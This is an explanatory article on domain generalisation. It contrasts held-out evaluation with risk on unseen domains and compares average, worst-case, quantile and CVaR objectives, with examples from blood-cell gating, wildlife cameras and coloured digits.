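# Domain generalisation as a learning goal, and how it differs from held-out evaluation

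## What does an ordinary held-out test measure?

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a predictor on data from several settings, such as hospitals, cameras or artistic styles, so that it makes few mistakes in a setting that contributed no training data. These settings are called domains. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey of the field by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a predictor that is trained on sketches, cartoons and paintings and then has to classify photographs.

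Most tests of a predictor are held-out evaluations. The tester sets aside a random part of the available examples, trains the predictor on the rest, and counts its mistakes on the part set aside. Because those examples come from the same domains as the training examples, the count is evidence about performance in those domains. Whether it is also evidence about a new domain depends on how closely the new domain resembles the old ones, which a held-out test does not measure.

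### Loss, risk and the random split

In supervised learning, the data are pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$, and a predictor $f$ is a function that guesses the label from the input. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) uses the example of recognising Mary's face, where $x$ is an image and $y$ is 1 if the image shows Mary and 0 if it does not. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ scores each guess against the label. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one.

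The pairs come from some probability distribution $P$ over inputs and labels. The risk of $f$ on $P$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

With the 0-1 loss, the risk is the error rate that $f$ would show on an endless supply of examples from $P$. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$. What people have is a finite sample of $n$ examples, and the average loss on that sample is the empirical risk:

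$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Ordinary training searches a family of predictors for one with low empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

The empirical risk on the training examples usually underestimates the true risk, because training picked $f$ to fit those examples. A family of functions rich enough to memorise the labels can reach zero training error and still do no better than chance on new inputs. Practitioners therefore split the data at random into three parts. They use the training set to fit models and the validation set for model selection. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses that term for the choice of hyperparameters (settings that training itself does not adjust), training checkpoints and architecture variants. The selected model's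 validation score also tends to be too optimistic, because the model was chosen for having the best score among many. Practitioners therefore leave the test set untouched until the end.

The argument for trusting the test set is short. Take $f$ as fixed, and let the test set hold $m$ examples, none of which influenced $f$. If each of them comes from $P$, then each single loss has expectation $R_P(f)$, and so does the average:

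$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\Big] = R_P(f)$$

This is what "unbiased" means. The test score may come out too high or too low, but it does not lean either way.

Now suppose the predictor is used on examples from a different distribution $Q$. The test average still estimates $R_P(f)$, but the risk that matters in practice is $R_Q(f)$, which does not appear in the derivation. More test data from $P$ only makes the estimate of $R_P(f)$ more precise. At a true error rate of 2% on $P$, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points with 10,000 independent test examples and about 0.014 with a million.

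Learning theory has the same limit, in a place where it is easy to miss. Baxter restates a classical bound for predictors with yes-or-no outputs. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the family, which is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor in the family satisfies

$$R_P(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{32}{n}\Big(d\log\frac{2en}{d} + \log\frac{4}{\delta}\Big)}$$

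The bound holds for any distribution $P$, provided that the sample and the data the predictor is later used on both come from $P$. It gives no guarantee for data from a different distribution.

### A case from the blood laboratory

*Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) describes a problem where that condition routinely fails. A flow cytometer measures physical and chemical attributes of individual cells, turning a patient's blood sample into a long list of vectors, one per cell. Before a pathologist can use the list, somebody has to separate the relevant cells from the rest. For a leukaemia diagnosis, the relevant cells are lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, and other cells can interfere with the analysis.

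Laboratories do this by hand, in a process called gating. An expert works through a sequence of two-dimensional scatter plots, drawing a line or polygon on each to exclude unwanted cells. A modern laboratory handles dozens of cases a day and keeps the gated records of past patients. It would like to use those records to train a classifier that can label the next patient's cells, for which no labels exist.

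The position of the cloud of points that marks the lymphocytes varies slightly between patients, partly because of biology and partly because of measurement. The task is feasible because some tendencies hold for every patient. Lymphocytes have low values of an attribute called side-scatter and high values of a surface marker called CD45, even if "low" and "high" shift a little between patients.

Formally, each patient is a domain. In *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) define a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. Here, that is the joint distribution of cell measurements and cell types in one patient's blood. The past patients, whose labelled cells are the training data, are the source domains, and the new patient is the target domain.

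### Setting aside cells or setting aside patients

Suppose a laboratory has gated records from ten patients and wants to know how good its classifier is. It can hold data back in two natural ways.

It can pool all the cells and set aside a random fifth of them. Every test cell then comes from a patient whose other cells were in the training set. If each patient contributes equally many cells, the test score is an unbiased estimate of

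$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} R_{P_i}(f)$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution for patient $i$. This is the error rate to expect on further cells from the same ten blood samples. It is a perfectly well-defined quantity, and the laboratory has almost no use for it, because an expert has already gated those samples.

Another option is to set aside whole patients, say three of the ten, train on the other seven, and count the errors on the three. No cell from a test patient has then influenced the classifier, so the score estimates its error on new patients. This test is much closer to how the laboratory will use the classifier next week.

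If every patient had the same distribution, the two procedures would estimate the same risk. Their estimates can differ when patients differ and the classifier can exploit the difference. For example, one blood sample might go through the machine at a slightly high setting, which shifts all its readings upwards. A flexible classifier can learn the separate region of the measurement space where that patient's lymphocytes lie. This improves the test score under a split over cells, since the test set contains more cells from the same region. It doesn't help under a split over patients, and may cause errors if another patient's unwanted cells fall into that region.

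Blanchard and colleagues tested their approach on blood samples from 35 people, in which an expert had labelled the lymphocytes. They trained on 10 people, using 1,000 cells from each, and tested on the other 25. A standard support vector machine trained on the pooled cells mislabelled 1.41% of cells in the training data sets and 2.32% in the test data sets. Three variants that treat the patients as related but distinct all showed a similar gap of about one percentage point.

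That gap may not come entirely from moving to new patients. The paper does not describe the 1.41% as a score on held-out cells, so part of the gap may be ordinary overfitting, which would also appear on new cells from the same ten people. Separating the two effects requires the error on held-out cells from those ten people, which the paper does not report. The 2.32% is also weak evidence about people with leukaemia, whose diagnosis was part of the motivation, because all 35 people were what the paper calls "normal patients".

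Muandet and colleagues ran a similar experiment that shows how much patients can vary. They used data from 30 patients who had received blood or marrow transplants, and the task was to identify a type of cell associated with a dangerous complication. They tested on one patient at a time, trained on the rest, and averaged the results. The pooled classifier reached 92.03% accuracy, with a spread of 8.21 points, which appears to be the standard deviation across patients. The relevant cells made up between 10% and 30% of each sample, so a rule that always answers "no" would score between 70% and 90%. Compared with that baseline, a spread of 8 points is large. A single accuracy figure from a random sample of pooled cells would not have shown this variation between patients.

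From here on, a held-out score means performance on new examples from the source domains, and an unseen-domain score means performance on a domain that supplied no examples for training or model selection.

### Where the problem came from

The idea of treating whole data sets as random draws predates the blood-cell problem. Baxter imagined a learner in an environment of related tasks, such as recognising particular faces or particular written characters. The learner receives $n$ tasks drawn from a probability distribution over tasks, and $m$ examples drawn from each task. This model lets us define precisely what it means to do well on a task that has not yet been drawn.

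Baxter's goal was different from domain generalisation. His learner outputs a family of predictors rather than a single one, and it is judged by how well the best member of the family does on each new task. Finding that member requires labelled examples of the new task, though learning from the old tasks should reduce how many are needed. He mentions an experiment, reported with Bartlett in 1998, that used 400 Japanese characters to learn a measure of distance between images and then kept that measure fixed while learning 2,600 further characters.

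Blanchard, Lee and Scott kept the two-stage sampling but removed the new patient's labels. Their predictor receives the cell to classify and the whole unlabelled sample from the new patient, so that it can adjust to where that patient's cells lie. They called this "learning marginal predictors", after the marginal distribution, which is the distribution of the inputs with the labels ignored. In a longer journal article, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) say that, to their knowledge, the 2011 paper was the first to propose the problem. An earlier version (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) credits the two-stage model to Baxter's papers of 1997 and 2000.

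The name "domain generalization" apparently first appeared in the paper by Muandet and colleagues, who introduce the problem with the same example of blood cells. The terminology has never fully settled. Some authors write "task" or "environment" instead of "domain", and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that causality researchers call the problem learning from multiple environments. In their definition, as in that of Wang and colleagues, the predictor works from a single input, without the accompanying sample from the new domain.

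### How the neighbouring problems differ

Several other machine learning problems also involve more than one distribution, and the blood laboratory can illustrate how they differ. In multi-task learning, the laboratory would use all its past patients together to get a better classifier for each of those same patients. In domain adaptation, it would wait for the new patient's sample and then train with its unlabelled cells. Muandet and colleagues object that this means repeating the process for every new patient, which takes too long for medical diagnosis. In transfer learning, an expert would gate at least a few of the new patient's cells to guide the training. Domain generalisation requires the classifier to be finished before the new patient arrives. The 2011 version still meets this requirement because it uses the new patient's unlabelled sample when it predicts, without retraining.

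The boundaries between these settings are clearer in the blood laboratory example than in the literature, where definitions of transfer learning vary. Blanchard, Lee and Scott assume labelled source data and a few target labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list unlabelled source data and labelled target data. Wang and colleagues say the source and target have different tasks. All of them agree that training uses target data, which is what matters for the comparison with domain generalisation. In the table, domain adaptation means the common variant without target labels.

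| Setup | What training may use | Where the test takes place |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Labelled examples from one domain | New examples from the same domain |
| Multi-task learning | Labelled examples from several domains or tasks | New examples from those same domains or tasks |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled examples from the sources, unlabelled examples from the target | The target |
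| Transfer learning | Data from the sources, some labelled examples from the target | The target |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled examples from the sources, nothing from the target | The target |

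## How is the goal of low risk on unseen domains written down?

The laboratory's classifier has to be finished before the next patient arrives, and it should then make few errors on that patient's cells. To turn this goal into a quantity that a computer can minimise, someone has to specify which new patients could turn up and how to combine the error rates on different patients into one number. Researchers combine these rates in at least three ways, and the choice can change which predictor counts as best, even when everyone agrees on the individual error rates.

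### Domains as random draws

The oldest formulation is the two-stage model that Blanchard and colleagues adopted from Baxter. It assumes a distribution $\mu$ over domains. Each draw from $\mu$ is itself a distribution $P$ over inputs and labels. In the blood laboratory example, a draw corresponds to a patient and the machine's settings that day.

The source domains $P_1, \dots, P_N$ are independent draws from $\mu$. Each source $P_i$ then supplies $n_i$ labelled examples, also independent draws. The target is one further draw from $\mu$, and the goal is a low expected risk on it:

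$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(f)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

The inner expectation is the ordinary risk on one domain. The outer one averages that risk over all the domains that might come up. This is ordinary generalisation moved up one level, with domains in the place of examples:

| Ordinary supervised learning | Domain generalisation |
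|---|---|
| A distribution $P$ over examples | A distribution $\mu$ over domains |
| Training examples from $P$ | Source domains from $\mu$ |
| Loss on one example, $\ell(f(x),y)$ | Risk on one domain, $R_P(f)$ |
| Expected loss on a fresh example | Expected risk on a fresh domain |

The argument for trusting a test set also applies to domains. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that the test domain is drawn independently of the predictor, so the risk on that domain is an unbiased estimate of the average risk over $\mu$. A hospital that had no influence on training is like a single test example.

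The parallel is imperfect because a tester can compute the loss on one example exactly, but can only estimate the risk on a domain from a sample of its examples. Error therefore comes both from having few domains and from having few examples in each. The error bound that Blanchard and colleagues prove for their method has a term for each source.

The natural thing to minimise in training is the same double average over the data at hand. If $\hat{R}_i(f)$ is the empirical risk on the examples from source $i$, this is

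$$\hat{R}_{\text{avg}}(f) = \frac{\hat{R}_1(f) + \hat{R}_2(f) + \dots + \hat{R}_N(f)}{N}$$

Every source has equal weight here, however many examples it supplied. Averaging over all the pooled examples gives the same number only if the sources are equally large. If one hospital sends 99,000 scans and another sends 1,000, the first hospital has 99% of the weight in the pooled average, although each hospital is one draw from $\mu$ in the two-stage model.

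### What the predictor may look at

If the predictor works from a single input $x$, the average objective becomes surprisingly simple. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, show that the domain drops out of the formula. Let $\bar{P}$ be the distribution that results from drawing a domain from $\mu$ and then drawing one example from that domain. Then

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = R_{\bar{P}}(f)$$

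$\bar{P}$ is called the "average" domain. The best predictor for a random new domain is the best predictor for $\bar{P}$, so finding it is an ordinary supervised problem. However, the training data are not independent draws from $\bar{P}$. For example, a thousand cells from one patient share that patient's peculiarities.

Blanchard and colleagues wrote down a different objective, since their predictor also receives the new patient's unlabelled cells. Write $P_X$ for the marginal distribution of the inputs in domain $P$. Their predictor has the form $f(P_X, x)$, and its idealised risk is

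$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(P_X,x),y)\big]$$

This risk is idealised because no laboratory knows $P_X$. A laboratory has only a finite sample of cells from the new patient, so the paper also defines a practical version of the risk that depends on the sample's size. The paper then treats the pair $\tilde{x} = (P_X, x)$ as one enlarged input, so the objective is again an ordinary supervised risk, over pairs of $\tilde{x}$ and $y$.

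The enlarged input can make predictions much more accurate. Suppose the task is to predict whether an annotator will label a joke as offensive, and each annotator is a domain. Annotators fall into two equally common groups, and for a certain kind of joke, one group chooses "offensive" 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Averaged over annotators, the two labels are equally likely, so a predictor that receives only the joke errs half the time whatever it answers, while one that also receives the annotator's group can err only 10% of the time.

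Zhu and colleagues use the term posterior drift for this situation, in which the best label for a given input varies substantially between domains. They give upper and lower bounds on the gain from using domain information. The gain is at most the probability that the best predictor with the information and the best predictor without it disagree. It is at least that probability with each disagreement weighted by the informed predictor's margin between its top label and the runner-up. In the joke example, the two predictors disagree half the time and the margin is 80 points, so the bounds are 40 and 50 points, and the actual gain is 40.

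Where one predictor is best on every domain, the gain is zero. Blanchard and colleagues single out the opposite extreme, where the distribution of the inputs fully determines the labelling rule. The ideal $f(P_X, \cdot)$ then does as well on each new domain as the best predictor anyone could build with that domain's labels. They observe that manual gating already relies on the input distribution to determine the labels, because the expert labels cells by looking only at where they lie in the scatter plots.

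Later work, including the survey by Wang and colleagues, mostly dropped the extra input. Zhu and colleagues attribute this largely to the data sets. After the blood-cell work, most research moved to computer vision, where one classifier can do well on photographs, sketches and paintings, so knowing the style adds little.

Some authors still use the older definition. *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger, 2023) defines the goal as learning a map from an unlabelled target sample to a predictor. Two papers can therefore both claim to study domain generalisation while only one lets the predictor use a sample of the target's inputs. A reader has to check this before comparing their scores. From here on, the predictor takes only $x$ as input.

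### Three ways to combine the risks

The average is only one way to turn many risks into one number. A cautious user might prefer to judge a predictor by the domain where it does worst. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of domains that could occur. The worst-case risk is

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{P\in\mathcal{D}} R_P(f)$$

A compromise is to ask for a risk level that the predictor stays under on most domains. For a chosen probability $\alpha$, the $\alpha$-quantile risk is

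$$R_{\alpha}(f) = \min\big\{t : \Pr_{P\sim\mu}\big[R_P(f)\le t\big]\ge\alpha\big\}$$

If $R_{0.9}(f)$ is 5%, there is at least a 90% chance that $f$ errs on at most 5% of examples in a new domain. Minimising this quantity over predictors is called quantile risk minimisation.

Suppose there are ten possible target domains, all equally likely, and we know exactly how well three predictors would do on each.

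| Predictor | Error rates on the ten domains | Average | 90% quantile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% on nine, 60% on one | 10.5% | 5% | 60% |
| B | 12% on all ten | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| C | 2% on eight, 30% on two | 7.6% | 30% | 30% |

C has the best average, A has the best 90% quantile, and B has the best worst case. The 90% quantile is the smallest error rate that at least nine of the ten domains do not exceed. Under A, nine domains have an error rate of 5% or less. Under C, only eight domains have an error rate of 2%, so the quantile is 30%, the error rate of the ninth.

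The winner on the quantile objective also depends on $\alpha$. C wins for $\alpha$ up to 80%, A wins above 80% and up to 90%, and B wins above 90%.

The table already contains everything there is to know about the three, so more data would not settle which is best. That depends on what the predictor is for and how much anyone can claim to know about the domains that will come up.

The average has the most convenient theory. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the risk of their method converges to the lowest achievable average risk as the numbers of domains and examples grow. The average is also a reasonable objective for an organisation that will run the predictor in many places and cares about the total number of mistakes. If the ten domains are hospitals of equal size, C makes the fewest mistakes overall. But patients at the two hospitals where it performs badly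 face an error rate of 30%, and they are not helped by its low error rates elsewhere. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) make the general objection in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that a predictor with a good average can still perform poorly on large subsets of the possible domains.

### Guarding against the worst domain

The worst-case objective answers that objection, since no domain can be sacrificed for the others. However, nobody can compute it from a finite number of sources. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains every conceivable domain, it contains one where all the labels are reversed. Similarly, *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (2024) observes that minimising the loss at the worst possible single input is generally impossible without having every input-output pair. As a compromise, it proposes bounding the average error under every sufficiently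 diverse distribution over the inputs.

Every usable version of the worst case therefore restricts $\mathcal{D}$ somehow. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), restricts it to mixtures of known groups. When the groups are the source domains, a mixture takes a share $q_i$ of its examples from source $P_i$, and the shares add up to 1. The risk on the mixture is the same weighted sum of the source risks:

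$$R_{q}(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,R_{P_i}(f)$$

This sum is largest when all the weight falls on the source with the highest risk. The maximum over every possible mixture is therefore the maximum over the $N$ sources, which training can minimise. The guarantee covers a hospital whose patients are a new mixture of groups seen in training. The paper keeps the set this small because a broader one, such as all distributions within some distance of the training data, can lead to overly pessimistic models by training them for implausible distributions.

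A small set has its own danger, which is that the worst source may look nothing like the worst target. Suppose the sources are nine of the ten domains in the example, and the missing one is the domain where A errs 60% of the time. On the sources, A never exceeds 5% and B never exceeds 12%. C reaches 30%, because at least one of its two bad domains must be among the nine. Group DRO would pick A, which does worst of all on the domain that is missing. (A held-out test on the nine sources would not reveal the problem either.)

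The worst source may also be worst only because its labels are much noisier than the others', a case that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses. Training concentrates on that source because its loss is high, and then either the predictor fits the noise or the source's loss stays higher than the others'. Large neural networks can also overfit, reaching a low loss on the worst source's training examples but doing badly on new examples from the same source, unless training includes strong enough regularisation (a penalty or other restraint on fitting the data too closely).

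Another approach is to state assumptions in advance about how domains may differ, and to let $\mathcal{D}$ contain every target compatible with them. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes an algorithm that estimates the worst-case risk over such a set. In one of its constructed examples, two classifiers kept their good source performance on every compatible target, while another reached an error rate of 90% on the worst one. The 90% figure depends on the assumptions, because allowing more kinds of difference makes the set larger and may raise the worst-case risk for all the classifiers.

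*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) takes the worst case without any such assumptions. It is motivated by the fact that large research hospitals have plenty of data, while remote rural populations have little. The research hospitals are not a random sample from a distribution that also contains the rural populations, so the paper does not assume a $\mu$. It also does not assume that the target is close to the sources in any sense.

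With so little to go on, a fixed promise such as "at most 10% errors on any target" can be impossible to keep. If all the observed populations are identical and the rural one is very different, the data contain no information about it. Dwork and her co-authors therefore make the promise relative. Fix a family $\mathcal{F}$ of predictors and an error limit $\beta$. Each source eliminates the predictors that exceed the limit there, and the survivors form a benchmark set:

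$$\mathcal{F}_\beta = \{f\in\mathcal{F} : R_{P_i}(f)\le\beta \text{ for every source } i\}$$

On any target $P_T$, the learned predictor $\hat{f}$ must do at least as well as the worst survivor, up to a small slack $\varepsilon$:

$$R_{P_T}(\hat{f}) \le \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_\beta} R_{P_T}(f) + \varepsilon$$

With the same nine sources, a family consisting of A, B and C, and $\beta$ set at 15%, C is excluded and A and B survive. A is the worse of the two on the missing domain, so the guarantee is an error rate of at most 60% plus $\varepsilon$. That is a poor guarantee, but it reflects the evidence, since the nine sources give no reason to prefer B to A. The guarantee is useful only when every predictor that does well on the sources also does well on the target.

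Dwork and colleagues also study a relaxed version, in which a survivor may exceed the limit on a small fraction of the sources, say 1%. This suits a user who suspects a few sources are anomalous. Relaxing the requirement can enlarge the benchmark set but never shrink it, so the guarantee is either weaker or unchanged. However, the worst-case number of labelled examples needed no longer grows with the number of sources.

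### Staying under a limit on most domains

Eastwood and colleagues regard the worst-case objective as too conservative, because it can make a predictor worse on nearly every domain to improve it on one that will hardly ever occur. In the example, B avoids A's failure on the tenth domain but has more than twice A's error rate on the other nine. They argue that the shifts seen between training domains are evidence about which shifts are probable later, and that the objective should use this evidence. Their objective therefore uses the distribution $\mu$ again, but with the quantile in place of the mean.

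The user chooses the parameter $\alpha$ according to how cautious they want to be. At $\alpha = 1$ the objective is the worst-case risk, excluding domains that have probability zero. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is the median risk, which coincides with the average objective if the mean and median are equal for every predictor. In the example they differ for C, which has a median of 2% and a mean of 7.6%.

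A handful of sources is too few to read off a 90% quantile directly, so Empirical Quantile Risk Minimization (EQRM) estimates it. The algorithm computes the predictor's average loss on each of the $N$ sources, replaces each average with a small bell curve, and adds the curves up to get a smooth estimate of how the risk varies across domains. Then it finds the $\alpha$-quantile of that estimate and adjusts the predictor to lower it. Without the smoothing, the estimate would imply that no new domain can be worse than the worst source. The bell curves extend past that point, but how far is an assumption the user makes by choosing their width.

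Eastwood and colleagues tested this on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, where each camera is a domain and the task is to recognise the species. They used 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The figures below are average losses, not error rates, and lower is better.

| Method | Mean over test cameras | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
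| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, $\alpha = 0.90$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Both EQRM settings behave as intended. Training for the 90% quantile gives the lower 90% quantile, and training for the 99% quantile gives the lower worst case. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst training camera, but its result on its worst test camera was slightly worse than that of ordinary training. This is another example of the mismatch between worst source and worst target, though it is weak evidence because the worst case over 48 cameras depends on a single camera.

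EQRM also beat ordinary training on the mean, which is harder to explain because ordinary training is supposed to minimise the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few, or that the test cameras may not come from the same distribution as the training cameras. If the distributions do differ, the interpretation of the quantiles is also weaker, since $\alpha$ is a probability of success only when both groups of cameras come from the same $\mu$.

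A second experiment used a data set of molecules with 43,793 test domains. Ordinary training had the lowest mean loss, 0.051 against 0.053 for EQRM at $\alpha = 0.99$, but a much higher worst loss, 16.04 against 7.16. This looks like the expected trade-off of a slightly worse average for a better tail. But the domains contain only 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst loss may come from one or two unusual molecules. The comparison with group DRO is unusable because the quantiles in its row are identical to the camera figures, presumably through a copying error.

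Eastwood and colleagues concede that real domains are rarely i.i.d. (independent draws from one fixed distribution). Hospitals, for instance, share funders and suppliers. They propose making the assumption true by design, by selecting 100 US hospitals at random, collecting and labelling data from them, training with the desired $\alpha$, and then deploying at all US hospitals, where the predictor should succeed with probability of about $\alpha$. They admit that this would be expensive and would not protect against new hospitals. It also requires labelled data from every hospital selected, and Dwork and colleagues did without a distribution over domains because such data is lacking in rural areas. The plan is a good one for a health ministry that can fund the data collection, but it is not much help to someone who must work with a few existing data sets, such as five from different universities.

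### Leaving the choice to the person who deploys the model

All the objectives so far require a choice before training starts. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) argues that whoever trains the model is usually the wrong person to make that choice. In its example, an engineer uses data from hospitals across Europe to build a model for medical software. The engineer doesn't know whether a given copy will run inside Europe or elsewhere, or how cautious the doctor who uses it will want to be. The doctor knows more about both, but is not there during training.

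They call the engineer the learner and the doctor the operator. They represent the learner's uncertainty as a set of possible distributions, without assigning probabilities to them. One predictor is better than another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set. If the set contains all ten domains of the example, this rule cannot rank A, B and C, because each beats each of the others in at least one domain. Ranking them takes a further judgement, which they think the operator should make.

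Their practical proposal is a predictor with an extra input, $h(x, \lambda)$, where $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how much the operator wants to avoid risk. Training covers the whole range of $\lambda$, and the operator sets the value at deployment. Each $\lambda$ corresponds to an objective called conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance. Roughly, it is the average risk over the worst $1-\lambda$ share of the domains:

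$$\text{CVaR}_\lambda(f) = \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\int_{\lambda}^{1} R_u(f)\,du$$

where $R_u$ is the quantile risk from before. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the plain average, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 it becomes the worst case. Singh and colleagues considered letting the operator choose any weights for the domains. They rejected this because the weights would be hard to interpret, and an operator might give more weight to the easy domains.

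Conditional value-at-risk and the quantile can give very different results. The 90% quantile of A would be 5% whether A erred 60% or 100% of the time on its bad domain, because the quantile does not depend on how large the errors are in the worst tenth of domains. Conditional value-at-risk averages over that tenth. Under conditional value-at-risk in the ten-domain example, C is best for $\lambda$ below 0.44 and B is best above it. A is never best, so an operator who preferred A for its 90% quantile could not obtain it from this system at any setting.

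The learner still has to decide how to divide training effort among the values of $\lambda$. Singh and colleagues treat an even split as a specific assumption about what operators want rather than a neutral choice. Their algorithm instead recomputes the split at each training step, searching for a change to the predictor that improves the objective for some values of $\lambda$ without making it worse for any other.

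To test this, they measured regret, which is how much worse a model does than the best model for the operator's actual $\lambda$, and took the maximum over all $\lambda$. One task was to predict hourly bicycle rentals, with the seasons of one year as sources and those of the next year as targets. The maximum regret was 4.81 for a model trained on the average, 0.66 for one trained on the worst case, and 0.42 for their model. Training on the worst case alone therefore gave most of the improvement over the average. This is weak evidence, because the task had only four source seasons and four target seasons.

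Singh and colleagues also object to the distribution $\mu$. Following the statistician Peter Walley, they argue that assuming a distribution over domains in effect brings back the assumption that training and deployment data share one distribution. For the average objective, their argument is nearly the same as the result of Zhu and colleagues, who reduce the problem to a single average domain. The argument is less convincing against the quantile, where the way the data divide into domains still matters. If the ten domains merged into one, A's 90% quantile would go from 5% to 10.5%.

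Direct published replies to the proposal are hard to find. Eastwood and colleagues had earlier suggested that people in medicine could specify the quantile they care about, which gives the user the same kind of choice, but before training. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that training for a continuum of objectives takes more computation and that operators may not be able to say how averse to risk they are.

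Their experiment with coloured digits points to a different difficulty. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, and the colour of a digit is a clue whose meaning changes between domains. Ordinary training reached 96.1% accuracy on a target where colour worked as it did in most of the training domains, and 28.3% on a target where the clue was reversed. Group DRO scored 54.1% and 75.5% on the same two targets. The model with the adjustable setting scored 95.8% with $\lambda = 0$ and 70.3% with $\lambda$ near 1. Each score is near the best for its target, but an operator would have to know which kind of target they were facing to get both. Used that way, $\lambda$ expresses a preference about risk and also carries information about the target domain, much like the annotator's group in the joke example.

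## Why must the target differ from every source, and what must it share with them?

The predictor with the adjustable setting did well on coloured digits only if its operator knew what kind of target was coming. Good results on the sources alone never establish how well a predictor will do on the target, because they carry over only to domains that are suitably related to the sources. Domain generalisation is concerned with targets that differ from every source but are still related to them. If the target only repeats or blends the sources, ordinary held-out tests already give its risk, and if it can be anything at all, no method is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

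### How new is a new domain?

The definition in the survey by Wang and colleagues requires the target distribution to differ from every source distribution, and the sources to differ from one another. In the two-stage model, whether the target is new depends on the draw. Blanchard and colleagues introduce the test distribution as "similar to but again distinct from" the training distributions, but their formal setting draws it from the same $\mu$ as the sources and does not rule out a repeat.

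How often the target repeats a source domain depends on $\mu$. If $\mu$ spreads its probability smoothly over a continuum of domains, a repeat has probability zero. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, assume a countable set of domains, so a source domain can recur at test time. With ten equally likely domains and nine independent draws as sources, the target is new only $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ of the time. Suppose a predictor errs on 3% of examples in familiar domains and 20% in new ones. Its average risk is then about 9.6%, far from its error rate in either kind of domain.

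So there is a good reason to require that the target differ from every source, but "unequal" is a very weak requirement. A clinic satisfies it even if 999 of every 1,000 patients come from the population of one source hospital and the remaining one comes from the population of another.

Such a clinic is a mixture of the sources, and its risk is the weighted sum that group DRO relies on. For a fixed predictor $f$ and a mixture $Q$ with shares $q_i$,

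$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

$$\phantom{R_Q(f)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_i}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,R_{P_i}(f)$$

because an expectation under a mixture is the weighted average of the expectations under its parts.

If a classifier errs on 4% of scans at one hospital and 10% at another, and a new clinic draws 30% of its patients from the first population and 70% from the second, the classifier will err on 8.2% of scans there. Whatever the shares, its error rate will lie between 4% and 10%. Held-out scores reported separately for each source therefore bound the error on any mixture of them, whereas a single pooled score reflects only the shares in the training data. The goal of domain generalisation adds something to held-out evaluation only when the target is not a mixture of the sources.

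The identity requires the joint distribution of inputs and labels at the new clinic to be a mixture of those at the two hospitals. If the clinic has a different scanner, its images may not match those of either hospital, and in that case the clinic is no longer a mixture of the two.

### What can change between domains

A joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

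Each factor can differ between domains. The names below for the resulting kinds of shift follow *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025).

| Kind of shift | What changes | What people usually assume stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | Older patients, but a given scan implies the same diagnosis |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | A disease is more common but looks the same |
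| Conditional covariate shift | $P(x\mid y)$ | No standard assumption | A machine setting raises the readings of every lymphocyte |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | No standard assumption | Two annotators label the same joke differently |

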